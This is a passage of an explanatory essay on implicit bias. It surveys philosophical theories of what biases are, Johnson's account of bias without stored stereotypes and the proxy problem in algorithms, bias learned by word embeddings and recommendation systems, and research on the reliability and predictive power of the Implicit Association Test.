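| Affirm a counter-stereotype | Less | Less | Less |
| Negate a stereotype | Less | More | More |
| Affirm a stereotype | More | More | Not tested |
| Negate a counter-stereotype | More | Less | Not tested |

The increase in bias among people who kept rejecting stereotypes fits Madva's view well. Madva acknowledges that the two missing conditions prevent a direct comparison between affirming and negating the same pairing. It is also unclear what people were thinking when they pressed "no". Some may have meant "that is false", but others may have meant only "that is one of the stereotypes", which does not deny the stereotype. *Biased by our imaginings* (Sullivan-Bissett, 2019) refers to further criticisms of this research by Johnson, Kopp and Petty.

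Moran and Bar-Anan (2013) avoided both problems by using imaginary aliens and sounds. One alien appeared just before a horrifying scream began and another just before it stopped. Two others did the same with a relaxing melody. When asked, participants preferred the alien that ended the scream to the one that ended the melody. On an implicit test, however, they preferred both aliens paired with the melody to both paired with the scream. They understood which alien brought relief, but their implicit attitudes reflected only which sound each alien accompanied. This seems to be the best evidence for Madva's account.

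Moran and Bar-Anan's result conflicts with a 2014 experiment by Zanon and colleagues, who told participants that an unfamiliar word meant the opposite of the pleasant word shown with it. Participants then implicitly disliked the unfamiliar word, so in this case the relation between the words mattered as well as their pairing. The results may differ because Zanon's participants were told the rule, while Moran and Bar-Anan's had to learn it by watching.

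Hardly any evidence yet supports Madva's claim that different wordings of the same thought have different effects. In an experiment by Mendoza and colleagues (2010), participants had to "shoot" armed people in pictures and spare unarmed ones. Rehearsing "If I see a person with a gun, then I will shoot" made them more accurate, but rehearsing "I will always shoot a person I see with a gun" did not. Madva suggests that the first version helps because its words follow the order of the task. But the second version is also harder to understand quickly, and could be read as a plan to use a gun to shoot someone.

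### Short-lived effects and mixed measures

Madva also objects that the experiments cited for the belief view tested people immediately, so they may have changed a test result and not a lasting attitude. Some training has had longer-lasting effects. Practising counter-stereotypes has reduced bias for at least a day, and patients recovering from alcoholism who spent four 15-minute sessions practising avoidance of pictures of alcohol were less likely to relapse a year or more later. But short-lived effects are not unique to arguments. Spaulding (2021), in *Beliefs and biases*, cites work by Lai and colleagues in which many interventions, including vividly imagining someone who defies a stereotype, reduced bias for only hours or days.

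Implicit tests measure several things at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a model that divides performance into four parts: the automatic association, the ability to work out the right answer, the ability to override the association, and general habits such as favouring the right-hand key. So an argument that makes people try harder could improve their scores without changing the association.

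*What we can and can't infer about implicit bias from debiasing experiments* (Byrd, 2019) argues that if some interventions don't work through association, both the received view and its recent rival are false. An account in which different kinds of process interact would then be more plausible, and it fits the mixed results. The experiments with tribes and single revealing statements count strongly against the claim that only repeated pairing matters, but the one with aliens is hard to explain if implicit attitudes are simply beliefs. Nearly all the clearest results on both sides concern tribes, aliens or strangers that participants had known about for only minutes. A racial bias held since childhood may change less easily, or in a different way.

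### Positions between belief and association

Levy, in *Implicit attitudes and moral responsibility*, agrees with Mandelbaum that implicit attitudes are more than associations. People will pay extra for clothing that an admired celebrity has worn, but less if someone has washed it since. Most people have pleasant associations with clean laundry, so adding up associations would not predict the lower price. People seem to unconsciously treat the celebrity's touch as something that washes off.

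But Levy also thinks that implicit attitudes lack too many features of belief to count as beliefs. In an experiment by Paul Rozin and colleagues, people were reluctant to take sugar from a jar labelled "not poison", even though they had put the label on themselves. Levy thinks the process behind their reluctance ignores the word "not". He calls such states "patchy endorsements". They represent the world as being a certain way, but they are involved in only some of the inferences that beliefs are, and only some kinds of evidence change them. A person can have a patchy endorsement without agreeing with it.

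*A patchier picture still*, a reply to Levy, argues that this view requires a clear gap between the least responsive belief and the most responsive implicit attitude. According to the paper, no such gap exists, because some ordinary beliefs respond less to evidence than some implicit attitudes do. Levy could answer that the two differ in how they respond to evidence, not in how much. A person with a stubborn belief registers contrary evidence but resists it, whereas a state that is insensitive to negation responds to "not poison" much as it does to "poison". That answer depends on how general this insensitivity is, which the experiments have not settled.

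Schwitzgebel avoids the choice by treating belief as a broad set of tendencies to speak, feel, reason and act. Jo has some of the tendencies of a person who believes in equal trustworthiness and lacks others. Similarly, a computer that crashes only after printing is neither simply stable nor simply unstable, and how to describe it depends on what the user wants to do. Someone predicting which side Jo will take in a debate can say that she believes in equality, but a Black builder should not assume that she will give him a fair hearing. Schwitzgebel sees no benefit in adding that she holds both beliefs, because describing when she acts in each way is clearer.

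This seems right as a description of Jo, but it doesn't identify what causes her to choose Peter. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises the general worry that if a tendency is defined by behaviour, citing the tendency may only redescribe that behaviour. To explain a particular choice, we still have to find out what produced the tendency.

Sullivan-Bissett proposes that implicit biases are unconscious imaginings. Imagining has content, but unlike belief it isn't tied to truth, so a biased imagining could survive strong evidence against it. Jo also wouldn't be contradicting herself, because people can easily imagine what they believe to be false. And since imaginings can be thoughts or images, the proposal allows for biases with different structures. Sullivan-Bissett prefers this account to alief because it uses a familiar mental state instead of inventing a new one. Nanay (2021), in *Implicit Bias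 as Mental Imagery*, similarly argues that the state responsible is mental imagery, a form of perceptual processing that sensory input does not directly trigger, rather than a mere association or an attitude to a proposition.

The imagination account fits many results because it rules out so few. If an imagining may or may not change after a good argument, neither outcome counts against the account. The account also needs to explain why this imagining affects Jo's actions, when people imagine many things without acting on them.

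### What each view predicts about Jo

Spaulding argues that neither side can say whether a bias responds to evidence until they know what the bias represents. If Jo's bias is that Black builders overcharge, a study of cheating in exams has little bearing on it. Suppose instead that her bias represents Black people as less likely to keep their word. Jo reads a convincing study that finds no such difference. Later she deals with dozens of reliable Black tradespeople. Finally, she has to choose one of two strangers as a tennis partner for an afternoon, when it hardly matters whether either keeps promises.

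| View | After the study | After the tradespeople | Choosing a tennis partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconscious belief | Bias weakens if the study reaches the relevant copy of the belief | Bias weakens, because they are evidence | Little or no bias |
| Frankish's two levels | The belief may remain, but a firmer commitment can restrain it | The belief may weaken | Little or no bias |
| Alief or association | Little direct change | Bias gradually weakens | Same unease as before |
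| Patchy endorsement | May fail to register "no difference" | Bias may weaken | Depends on whether the state can combine with her aim |
| In-between believing | Her stated view may change before her reactions do | More of her reactions match her stated view | No specific prediction |
| Unconscious imagining | May persist | No specific prediction | No specific prediction |

The reliable tradespeople don't help decide between belief and association, because each is both evidence and a pairing of "Black" with "reliable". An experimenter could separate the two by showing Jo many favourable pairings and telling her that a computer had generated them at random. The pairings would then be worthless as evidence, so they should change an association but not a belief.

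Jo's choice of tennis partner is a better test of whether she has a belief. A belief about keeping promises should affect her choice only when promises matter, just as a belief that some applicants quit early should not affect hiring for a three-month contract. An aversion triggered by seeing a Black person should affect her choice whatever she is choosing for. But if Jo avoided Black tennis partners, the reason might instead be a separate belief about who plays good tennis.

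### Having content and giving a reason

Even if Jo has no biased belief, her choice may still result from an intentional state, which is any state that is about something. An association between Black people and dishonesty connects two ideas that are each about something. Gendler says that aliefs have content, though not necessarily a proposition. Imaginings clearly have content too. Jo's bias could therefore depend on what she represents even if the belief view is wrong.

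But an explanation by belief and desire normally gives the person's reason for acting, as well as naming a state with content. If Jo wants an honest builder and believes that Paul is probably dishonest, choosing Peter makes sense from her point of view, even though the belief is false and unfair. If the sight of Paul merely makes her uneasy, the unease may cause her to choose Peter, but Paul's supposed dishonesty is not her reason. In the same way, fear explains why a visitor steps back from the glass, although the visitor sees no good reason to. Imagining something has the same limitation. In an example Gendler borrows, a man shrieks at a film about green slime. Imagining the slime explains the shriek, but it gives him no reason to leave the cinema, because he doesn't think the slime exists.

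*The fragmented mind* (a 2023 handbook chapter) distinguishes between attributing the content of a bias to the person and attributing it to "subpersonal" processes inside the person. If Jo's bias is a belief in the full sense, it is one of her own views, even if she would deny it. If it is an association, it may be only a fact about how her mind works, and arguing with her about trustworthiness would not address the cause.

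If a mental state provides a reason, its effect should change with the person's aims. The experiments on tribes, aliens and arguments mostly measured attitudes with timed tests and did not vary participants' aims. The field experiments by Bartoš and colleagues came closer to testing this, because they compared employers with landlords, whose aims differ.

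## The view that a bias can be a rule that is nowhere represented

Beliefs, associations, aliefs and imaginings are all mental states that link a group with a trait or a feeling. In *Algorithmic Bias*, the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson (2020) argues that a bias can exist without any such state. A person or a machine might reliably infer "she is unsuited to mathematics" from "she is a woman" without representing, even unconsciously, the general claim that women are unsuited to mathematics. Searching for a prejudiced belief would then fail to reveal the bias.

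### Different routes to the same verdict

Johnson's dissertation, *Cognition and the Structure of Bias*, begins with Mary, who applies to three graduate programmes in mathematics. All three reject her. The first evaluator, Mr. T, has written books arguing that women are naturally worse than men at abstract thinking. The second, Ms. O, professes egalitarian views but feels Mary is less suitable, for reasons she never spells out and couldn't defend. The third is a computer program called Hal, trained on records of which past students went on to successful careers.

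Mr. T, Ms. O and Hal all start from the information that Mary is a woman and reach the verdict that she is unsuitable. Mr. T relies on a stored stereotype. Ms. O, as Johnson describes her, relies on an automatic association between women and being bad at maths. Hal has neither, only patterns in how it organises information about past students.

Johnson uses *k*-nearest neighbours, a simple machine learning method, to show how this could work. The machine stores past cases with their labels, finds the *k* cases most similar to a new one, and gives the new case the most common label among them. In one of her examples, it tells skis from snowboards by length and width. If four of the five stored objects closest in size to a new object are snowboards, it outputs "snowboard".

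The same code can classify people. Suppose it stores people's ages and whether they are good with computers, and has to classify Jan, who is 72. The five people closest to her in age are 69, 70, 73, 74 and 76, and four of them are bad with computers, so the code classifies Jan as bad with computers too. The code contains no rule that elderly people are bad with computers. It only measures distances and counts votes, and if the older people in the records had been good with computers, it would have classified Jan as good with them. Johnson calls a bias of this kind "truly implicit".

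A person might do something similar. One of Jan's colleagues helps her join a Zoom interview because he believes that elderly people are bad with computers. Another helps her too, but can't say why and sincerely reports that elderly people are as good with computers as anyone. The second colleague may unconsciously believe otherwise. But she may instead just be comparing Jan with older people she has met, in which case her mind, like the machine, contains the individual cases but no stereotype about the group.

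### Why some rules cannot be stored premises

Even Mr. T relies on a rule that he doesn't store as a belief. His reasoning looks like this:

1. Mary is a woman.
2. Women are unsuited to mathematics.
3. Therefore, Mary is unsuited to mathematics.

Suppose a thinker could draw conclusion 3 from premises 1 and 2 only if he also held a further premise, "if 1 and 2 are true, then 3 is true". He would then need another premise to get from those three to the conclusion, and another after that, without end. Lewis Carroll made this point in 1895, in a dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. At some stage the thinker has to draw the conclusion without adding a premise. His readiness to do so is part of how his mind works rather than another belief.

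If a mind can go from 1 and 2 to 3 without a stored instruction, another mind could in principle go straight from 1 to 3. Dennett's mouse may do this, turning right at the sight of a cat without any belief about cats.

The regress proves only that some general rules, which apply to any subject, must operate without being premises. It doesn't prove that anyone has a rule about women and mathematics in particular. The nearest-neighbour machine partly fills this gap by showing how a general procedure and a set of stored cases can together produce a step about one group. Both arguments establish that people *could* have biases of this kind, but neither shows how many do.

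A second worry is that stored stereotypes may explain too little. Johnson (2019), in *The Psychology of Bias*, describes the "homunculus fallacy", the mistake of explaining intelligent behaviour by an equally intelligent cause inside the head. In the film *Inside Out*, a girl pushes away her broccoli because Disgust, a little figure in her head, finds it disgusting. This leaves Disgust's own behaviour unexplained. Explanations in psychology have to end in steps simple enough to need no further thinker, such as measuring distances and counting votes.

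### Whether the rule is a tacit belief

One might reply that the second colleague tacitly believes that elderly people are bad with computers. People seem to have many beliefs that they have never put into words. Most people believe that a piano won't fit in a teacup, though few have ever thought about it. On views like Schwitzgebel's, which treat belief as a set of tendencies, a belief doesn't require a stored representation. If so, Johnson has described an unusual way of having an attitude rather than a bias without an attitude.

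This reply faces the same objection as Schwitzgebel's view, which is that citing the belief may only redescribe the behaviour. *Understanding implicit bias*, which defends a version of the dispositional view, accepts that dispositionalists should explain what their view adds to our understanding of implicit bias. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, compares the situation to a chess player who consciously plans each move and is surprised when an opponent complains about always facing an early queen. The pattern is real, but the player never had a plan to bring the queen out early.

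Johnson also distinguishes representing something from merely carrying information about it. *Unconscious Perception and Unconscious Bias* (Johnson 2023) points out that the angle of a rock's shadow carries information about the time of day, but the shadow isn't a mental state. Similarly, the machine's records carry the information that the older people in them tend to be bad with computers, but it doesn't follow that the machine represents this as a fact about older people.

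The difference could be tested by checking whether the colleague can use the *general* claim. Someone who holds it can reason backwards and guess that an unknown colleague who repairs everyone's laptop is probably young. A rule that only leads from "elderly" to "bad with computers" doesn't support that guess. Changing the colleague's aims is otherwise a good test for belief, but it wouldn't help here, because both colleagues end up believing that Jan is bad with computers, and that belief will combine with their aims in the usual way. Both will offer help with Zoom, and neither will let the belief affect their choice of gardening partner.

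The two colleagues should also respond differently to a survey showing that older people are just as good with computers. The survey contradicts what the first colleague believes, but the second already agrees with it. If the second colleague's judgments come from comparing people with others she remembers, they will change only when she meets or recalls different people. Crediting her with a tacit belief would make sense if she passed both tests, but if she failed them, the word "belief" would add nothing to a description of the rule.

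### Bias as a function and bias as a departure from a norm

Johnson concludes that a bias is defined by its function, whatever it consists of. That function is to deal with underdetermination, which occurs when the evidence fits more than one conclusion. For example, a flat picture of a shaded circle could show a bulge, a hollow or a patch of ink, and the human visual system chooses between them by assuming that light comes from above. Animals in the deep sea, where light may come from cracks in the seabed, would do better with the opposite assumption.

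Johnson (2024), in *The (Dis)unity of psychological (social) bias*, defines a social bias by three features:

- It responds to underdetermination.
- Its input assigns someone, rightly or wrongly, to a social group.
- Its output attributes to that person a trait that is stereotypical of the group.

A stored belief, an association or a comparison with past cases can each play this role. The definition is also neutral about whether bias is good or bad, since the assumption about light is a bias and is usually helpful. Antony (2022), in *The Importance of Being Partial*, similarly holds that bias is neither good nor bad in itself and that people could not gain knowledge of the world without it.

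How a bias works still matters when someone tries to remove it. Johnson's example is the assumption that men are dangerous. In thought, it may rest on the idea that all men share a hidden nature that makes them dangerous. In vision, it may be a learned probability that makes an unclear object in a man's hand look like a weapon. She suggests countering the first with arguments and the second with practice on counterexamples. A person who has both could lose one and keep the other, which might explain why biases persist. But like Mandelbaum's idea of scattered copies of a belief, this explanation is hard to test unless it predicts which intervention will fail.

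Even the idea of a hidden nature may not require a stored belief. Johnson suggests that people may have an inborn mechanism that treats membership in certain categories as the cause of visible traits, without representing what the cause is. She cites an experiment by Taylor and colleagues (2009), who told children aged 5 to 10 about a baby boy raised on an island of women and girls, or a baby girl raised among men and boys. They asked whether the child would like things such as tea sets or toy trucks. The children often answered according to the baby's sex, despite the upbringing. This result fits such a mechanism, but it fits an ordinary belief about boys and girls equally well.

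#### Kelly's alternative

Thomas Kelly's *Bias* (2022) defines bias as a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. For example, a biased coin departs from the even split of a fair one, and an evaluator who ignores a student's excellent grades departs from the norm of following the evidence. A bias in the ordinary, critical sense of the word is therefore bad by definition. This account explains why people often disagree about who is biased, since they may accept different norms. It also explains why people tend to think themselves less biased than others, since they judge everyone, including themselves, by their own norms.

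Both accounts have trouble defining the boundaries of bias. Johnson objects that a person who always mispronounces "Gödel" as "girdle" departs systematically from a norm without being biased. The review of Kelly's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds the example of an incompetent basketball referee who misunderstands the rules and wrongly calls the same foul against both teams equally often, favouring neither. Kelly replies that he aims to identify a theoretically useful notion, which may differ from ordinary usage at the margins. The reviewer thinks the difference is too large for this reply to work.

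Kelly also has to account for harmless biases, such as the visual system's assumption about light. He suggests that they violate a supposed norm of treating like cases alike. A donkey that always chooses the left of two identical bales of hay violates this norm but does nothing wrong. Johnson sees some agreement here between her account and Kelly's, because two identical bales are a case of underdetermination. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against positing a separate, uncritical sense of "bias".

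Johnson's *Bias, Norm, and Function* (2025) comments on Kelly's book. Kelly's reply, *In Defense of Bias* (2025), defends the norm-based account against her concerns and argues that many typical biases are not best understood in terms of underdetermination. When a judge acquits a friend despite overwhelming evidence of guilt, the bias consists in disregarding evidence that points clearly one way. Johnson could answer that no evidence ever strictly rules out every alternative, but then all judgments about the world involve underdetermination, so underdetermination can't help to distinguish the biased ones.

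This is the most serious form of the complaint that Johnson's account includes too much. Johnson accepts that "bias exists anywhere induction does", and leaves the question of which biases are bad to a separate theory. Antony's test is whether a bias tends to lead to the truth, and Johnson adds that the mechanism behind it matters too. Her neutral approach has an advantage in explaining unequal treatment, because it lets researchers study how a recruiter or a model arrives at a decision before agreeing on which norms apply. Kelly's account is more useful for explaining what is wrong with the decision.

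### Proxies

Another of Jan's colleagues never considers her age. He knows that she trusts Fox News, whose median viewer in 2016 was 65, and concludes that she is bad with computers. He will tend to treat older people as bad with computers even if he has never noticed the connection with age, and telling him to disregard age won't change what he does. Johnson calls this the proxy problem. A programmer who removes race from a lending model faces it too, because the model can use postcodes to similar effect.

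It is less clear that such a colleague has a *social* bias by Johnson's own definition, since his input is a taste in television, not a social group. She answers that what a bias is about can depend on the decider's surroundings. In her example, an evaluator, Dr. R, avoids all information about gender and rejects Mary for low test scores. Johnson says one could argue that Dr. R's method is a form of gender bias if women score lower because they have less access to test preparation, and this wider pattern also explains why the method tends to exclude them.

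On this view, two evaluators could follow the same procedure, and only the one in an unequal society would be biased. That makes sense if the aim is to trace an injustice to its source. It is less helpful for predicting what Dr. R will do, since the procedure alone determines that. The subtitle of Johnson's 2025 article *The Hard Proxy Problem*, "proxies aren't intentional; they're intentional", uses the word first to mean "planned" and then to mean "about something". A proxy may be about a group even if nobody plans to use it.

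Lawyers and programmers have not agreed on what counts as a proxy. According to *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the *California Law Review*, American courts have accepted location and ancestry as proxies for race, but have rejected pending criminal charges and certain hairstyles that correlate strongly with it. Online purchases can also reveal more about race than postcodes, the more common concern. The article concludes that no technical property makes a variable a racial proxy, and that deciding which variables count is partly a political choice.

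#### A screener with no gender variable

Suppose a program screens job applicants and has no information about gender. It accepts 50 percent of applicants without a career gap and 20 percent of those with one. Among men, 10 percent have a gap, and among women, 40 percent. The acceptance rates are then

$$\text{men: } 0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.47 \qquad \text{women: } 0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.38$$

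The 9-point difference is the 30-point penalty for a career gap multiplied by the 30-point difference in how common gaps are. An experimenter who changed only the name on a résumé would find no effect, as with the pymetrics software. The ratio of the two rates is 0.81, so the screener would also pass the regulators' rule of thumb.

The employer could delete the career-gap variable, but if the variable predicts performance, fewer of the people accepted may do well. Suppose that 60 percent of applicants without a gap would do the job well, compared with 40 percent of those with one, and that gender makes no further difference. With 1,000 applicants of each gender, the original screener accepts 850 people, of whom 490 would do well. If the employer deletes the variable and accepts 850 people at random, women and men have equal chances, but only about 468 of those accepted would do well. The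 number falls because the deleted variable carried information about performance as well as gender.

A third option is to "purge" the variable by removing only the part that gender predicts. In a simple version, the program compares each applicant's career gap with the average for their gender, since gaps are less common among men than among women.

| Use of the career gap | Men accepted | Women accepted | Would do well, of 850 accepted |
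|---|---|---|---|
| As it stands | 47% | 38% | 490 |
| Deleted | 42.5% | 42.5% | 468 |
| Purged | 42.5% | 42.5% | 487 |

Purging keeps nearly all the useful information and removes the difference between the groups. But the program now has to use each applicant's gender, and it treats people with the same record differently. Among applicants without a gap, it accepts 54.5 percent of women and 45.5 percent of men. A name-swap test would now show a bias of 9 percentage points in favour of women, where before it showed none. Johnson is open to this kind of solution and agrees that a system may need to refer to race or gender openly to counteract the proxies.

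Real systems are harder to correct because they use many variables. If the employer deletes the career gap, years of continuous experience may give much of the same information. The figures for who "would do well" can also be misleading. If managers give lower ratings to people who took time off, the career gap will predict poor ratings even when the work is equally good. Johnson makes a similar point about philosophy departments that judge applicants by their publications. Women make up about 25 percent of philosophy faculty but write only 14 to 16 percent of the papers, so a committee that hides names and counts publications will still disadvantage women. The traditional measure of academic success is itself partly a product of past inequality, so it may not show whether the committee loses accuracy by ignoring publications.

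### How statistical learning puts these patterns into machines

A learning system can pick up a social pattern from its data in several ways. In Johnson's computer example, a programmer might collect the data at a library on the day when teenagers are teaching residents of a care home to use social media. The people who label the data might underrate older people's skills. Or the data might accurately show that older people are worse with computers on average, perhaps because fewer of them had the chance to learn. Better data collection would correct the first two problems but not the third.

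Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) gave an early demonstration with ordinary text in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They studied word embeddings, which represent each word as a long list of numbers. A program adjusts the numbers so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. The main set was built from 840 billion words of internet text.

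The researchers adapted the Implicit Association Test by replacing reaction times with the similarity between words. For a given name, the score is

$$\text{score} = \text{average similarity to pleasant words} - \text{average similarity to unpleasant words}$$

A name with an average similarity of 0.30 to the pleasant words and 0.20 to the unpleasant ones has a score of 0.10. The test compares the average scores of two groups of names. Names common among white Americans were closer to pleasant words than names common among Black Americans were, and this was also true of the names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment. Female names were closer to family words and male names to career words, and male terms were closer to science and maths than to the arts.

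These embeddings fit Johnson's description well. The program followed one general procedure for all words, and nobody gave it a rule about women or Black people. Some of the patterns it learned were also true, as the gender associations of occupations in the embeddings correlated at about 0.9 with the actual share of women in those occupations. Accurate text about the workforce would therefore be enough to make a learning system connect women with nursing, even without prejudiced text.

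Like associations, word embeddings may link two words more strongly even when a sentence denies the connection. Embeddings also make no decisions, so a bias in them affects applicants only if some later step uses it. Learned patterns also don't determine what a system will do after further training. The texts that newer language models learn from still contain many of the same patterns, but most of the recent models that Gao and colleagues tested did not penalise Black names.

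Machines can also learn from people's choices, and those choices may not match what the people want. In the 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London used a program to do the first screening of applicants. Its developers wrote it after carefully studying how staff did this screening. In 1988, an inquiry found that the program unfairly rejected women and people with non-European names.

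In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) argue that such copying is worse when the choices are quick and automatic. Suppose that hurried users click on 60 percent of posts from their own group and 50 percent of posts from another, but would click on both equally often if they stopped to think. An algorithm that treats every click as a preference will show them more of their own group's posts, though neither the users nor the programmers wanted this.

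In a laboratory experiment, algorithms trained on more automatic choices tended to be more biased. The researchers then audited two Facebook systems in the United States and India. People respond to posts in the News Feed fairly automatically, while they choose more deliberately from the friends suggested under "People You May Know". The News Feed was less likely to show white users posts from their Black friends, and less likely to show Muslim users posts from their Hindu friends. The researchers detected no such bias in the friend suggestions. The Facebook comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because the two systems differ in much more than how quickly people respond to them. If the explanation is right, a hiring program trained on recruiters' quick first sorting of résumés should be more biased than one trained on the same recruiters' slower decisions.

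## The view that the cause lies in the situation, and what implicit tests predict

The explanations so far place the cause of a bias inside the decision-maker, as a taste, a belief, an association or a rule. The situational view places it mainly in the surroundings, such as the neighbourhood, the workplace or the way a firm organises hiring. Much of the case for this view comes from a puzzle about the Implicit Association Test (IAT). One person's score can change a lot within weeks, and it only weakly predicts how that person treats others. But the average score for a city or a county hardly changes, and it tends to be higher where racial disparities are larger.

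### From reaction times to a score

In a race IAT, people use two keys to sort faces and words as fast as they can. The standard version has seven blocks of trials, as Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues (2021), in *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test*, explain. Three blocks are practice in sorting only faces or only words. In two others, white faces share a key with pleasant words and Black faces share one with unpleasant words. In the last two, the faces swap keys. The score, called *D*, compares the two pairings:

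$$D = \frac{\text{mean time (Black + pleasant)} - \text{mean time (white + pleasant)}}{\text{standard deviation of all times in both pairings}}$$

Someone who averages 800 milliseconds on the first pairing and 700 on the second, with a standard deviation of 250, scores 100/250 = 0.40. Someone who takes twice as long on every response has a difference of 200 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 500, and so gets the same score. Without dividing by the standard deviation, slower people would look more biased.

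Researchers usually read a score of zero as no preference. By that standard, more than 70 percent of white participants in one very large sample preferred white faces, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Blanton and colleagues argued in 2015 that the true neutral point is about half a standard deviation higher, so the usual reading overstates the share of biased people by about 30 percent. Greenwald and colleagues respond with a later analysis of 36 studies, in which the neutral point was almost exactly zero. Moving the neutral point changes how many people count as biased but not how well scores predict behaviour, because it shifts everyone equally.

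The larger problem is that people's scores are unstable over time. Greenwald and Lai (2020), in *Implicit Social Cognition*, pooled 58 results in which people took an IAT twice and found an average correlation of 0.50 between the two scores. Some other implicit tests are less stable; priming tests of attitudes, for example, average only 0.26. *Local Legislation is Associated With Regional Transgender Attitudes* cites a study in which race IAT scores taken two months apart correlated at 0.44, compared with 0.88 for people's stated racial preferences.

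Greenwald and colleagues accept that a single test can't diagnose an individual. They compare it to a blood pressure reading, which doctors repeat and average. If one test has a reliability of 0.50, the standard formula for the average of eight gives

$$\frac{8 \times 0.50}{1 + 7 \times 0.50} \approx 0.89$$

Researchers also found this when they averaged eight IATs that the same people took over two years. So the test seems to measure something stable in a person, but measures it poorly in one sitting.

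### How well scores predict behaviour

Three meta-analyses have pooled studies that compare people's IAT scores with how they treat or judge members of other groups. Anthony Greenwald, who led the development of the IAT, published the first in 2009 with Poehlman, Uhlmann and Banaji. It covered 122 reports, about half of them on relations between groups and the rest on subjects such as drug use and consumer choice. *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues, 2013) covered only race and ethnicity. *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues, 2018) is the largest of the three.

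| Meta-analysis | Evidence on relations between groups | IAT and behaviour | Stated attitudes and behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 review | 62 reports, 3,471 people | 0.24 (race) | 0.12 (race) |
| Oswald and colleagues | 46 reports, 5,433 people | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Kurdi and colleagues | 217 reports, 36,071 people | 0.10 | 0.15 (0.08 for stereotypes) |

The numbers in the last two columns are average correlations. A correlation of 0.10 means that IAT scores account for 1 percent of the variation in behaviour. If scores and behaviour both follow normal curves, someone with an above-average score has about a 53 percent chance of discriminating more than average, compared with 50 percent if the two were unrelated.

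The estimates have fallen over time. The blog Replication Index traces the decline from a correlation of 0.39 in a 2001 study. Oswald and colleagues added newer studies to the 2009 data and counted each measure of behaviour separately, whereas the earlier team had averaged them. They also corrected errors, including a result based on fabricated data.

The evidence doesn't support many psychologists' expectation that implicit bias would appear mainly in behaviour people don't control, such as posture and tone of voice. Oswald and colleagues found that IAT scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with such behaviour, which they could not distinguish from zero, and 0.13 with deliberate judgments about people. Kurdi and colleagues also found that the IAT predicted controlled and uncontrolled behaviour about equally well.

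The averages hide large differences between studies. Kurdi and colleagues calculated that the correlation in a new study could plausibly fall between −0.14 and 0.32. The average was 0.37 in the 13 cases with the best methods by their criteria and 0.02 in the 6 with the worst. The higher figure is encouraging for the test, but they identified some of these criteria by seeing which went with larger correlations. One criterion was whether the link to behaviour was a study's main subject, and researchers may be more likely to make it so once they have found a link. The typical study had only 40 participants, too few to reliably detect a correlation below 0.43, and Kurdi and colleagues write that many of the studies should never have been undertaken.

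Measurement error partly explains why IAT scores correlate weakly with behaviour. If the IAT and the measure of behaviour each have a reliability of 0.50, an observed correlation of 0.10 corresponds to a true correlation of 0.20, which is still modest. Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek argued in 2015 that such small effects can matter greatly to a society because they recur over many people and decisions. In their reply, *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*, Oswald and colleagues maintain that IAT scores are not good predictors of discrimination however one analyses the data.

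Both sides could be right, because a weak correlation between people's test scores and their behavior doesn't show that a bias has a weak effect. Suppose every recruiter associated Black applicants with poor work equally strongly, and this lowered those applicants' callback rate by 3 percentage points everywhere. The association would cause the whole gap, but recruiters' test scores would differ only by chance and so wouldn't predict their decisions. Finding out whether an association matters requires changing it and measuring whether decisions change too.

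### Changing the score

In *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures*, Forscher, Lai and colleagues (2019) combined 492 experiments, with 87,418 participants, that tried to change scores on implicit tests. Many procedures changed the scores, mostly by less than 0.3 standard deviations. Behaviour changed less, and the changes in scores did not account for the changes in behaviour. If the associations behind the scores were an important cause of discrimination, weakening them should have reduced discrimination.

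A small causal effect could easily have gone undetected, though. Suppose that raising the association by one standard deviation increases discrimination by 0.10 standard deviations. A procedure that lowers the association by 0.3 standard deviations would then reduce discrimination by 0.03 standard deviations, and a single experiment would need about 17,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that. The result therefore leaves open the possibility that associations do harm, but it is better evidence against the hope that a short exercise that improves people's scores will also change how they treat others.

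### Recruiters, supermarket managers and teachers

Most of these studies took place in laboratories. Three field studies by economists connect the IAT to real decisions and their consequences.

Dan-Olof Rooth's *Automatic associations and discrimination in hiring* (2010) began with a correspondence study in Sweden that compared male applicants with Swedish names to those with Arab-sounding names. Months later, just under 200 of the recruiters agreed to take IATs about the two groups. Recruiters with stronger negative associations had been about 5 percentage points less likely to invite the applicant with the Arab-sounding name. Kurdi and colleagues mention a later Swedish study by Jens Agerström and Rooth that used the same approach with obese applicants and also found that managers' scores predicted whom they had invited.

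These studies show that the link with behaviour isn't confined to undergraduates in a laboratory. They can't show that the association caused the decisions, because they measured recruiters' associations but didn't manipulate them. A recruiter who openly believes that Arab applicants work less hard would probably score high on the test, and so might one whose colleagues talk that way. The recruiters who agreed to take the test may also differ from those who refused.

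Glover, Pallais and Pariente (2017), in *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, came closer to an experiment. They studied new cashiers in 34 French supermarkets, where a scheduling system assigned cashiers to shifts with different managers almost at random. The managers took an IAT that paired North African and French names with words about job performance. On days with more biased managers, minority cashiers, but not other cashiers, missed work more often, scanned items more slowly and took longer between customers. Working only with unbiased managers would have raised the average minority cashier from the 53rd percentile of performance to the 79th.

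The managers apparently did this without open hostility. Minority cashiers didn't report disliking the biased managers more, but those managers came to their tills less often and asked less of them. An employer who looked only at average performance would have seen two groups performing about equally and missed that one was working at a disadvantage.

In *Implicit Stereotypes* (2019), Michela Carlana used a similar design with maths teachers in northern Italian middle schools. The teachers took an IAT that pairs men and women with science and the humanities. Carlana compared pupils within the same school, since Italian schools try to make their classes similar and parents have little say in which teacher their child gets. When a teacher's stereotype was one standard deviation stronger, the boys' lead in maths grew by about 0.03 standard deviations. Girls whose teachers had stronger stereotypes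 also became less confident in maths and tended to choose less demanding high schools.

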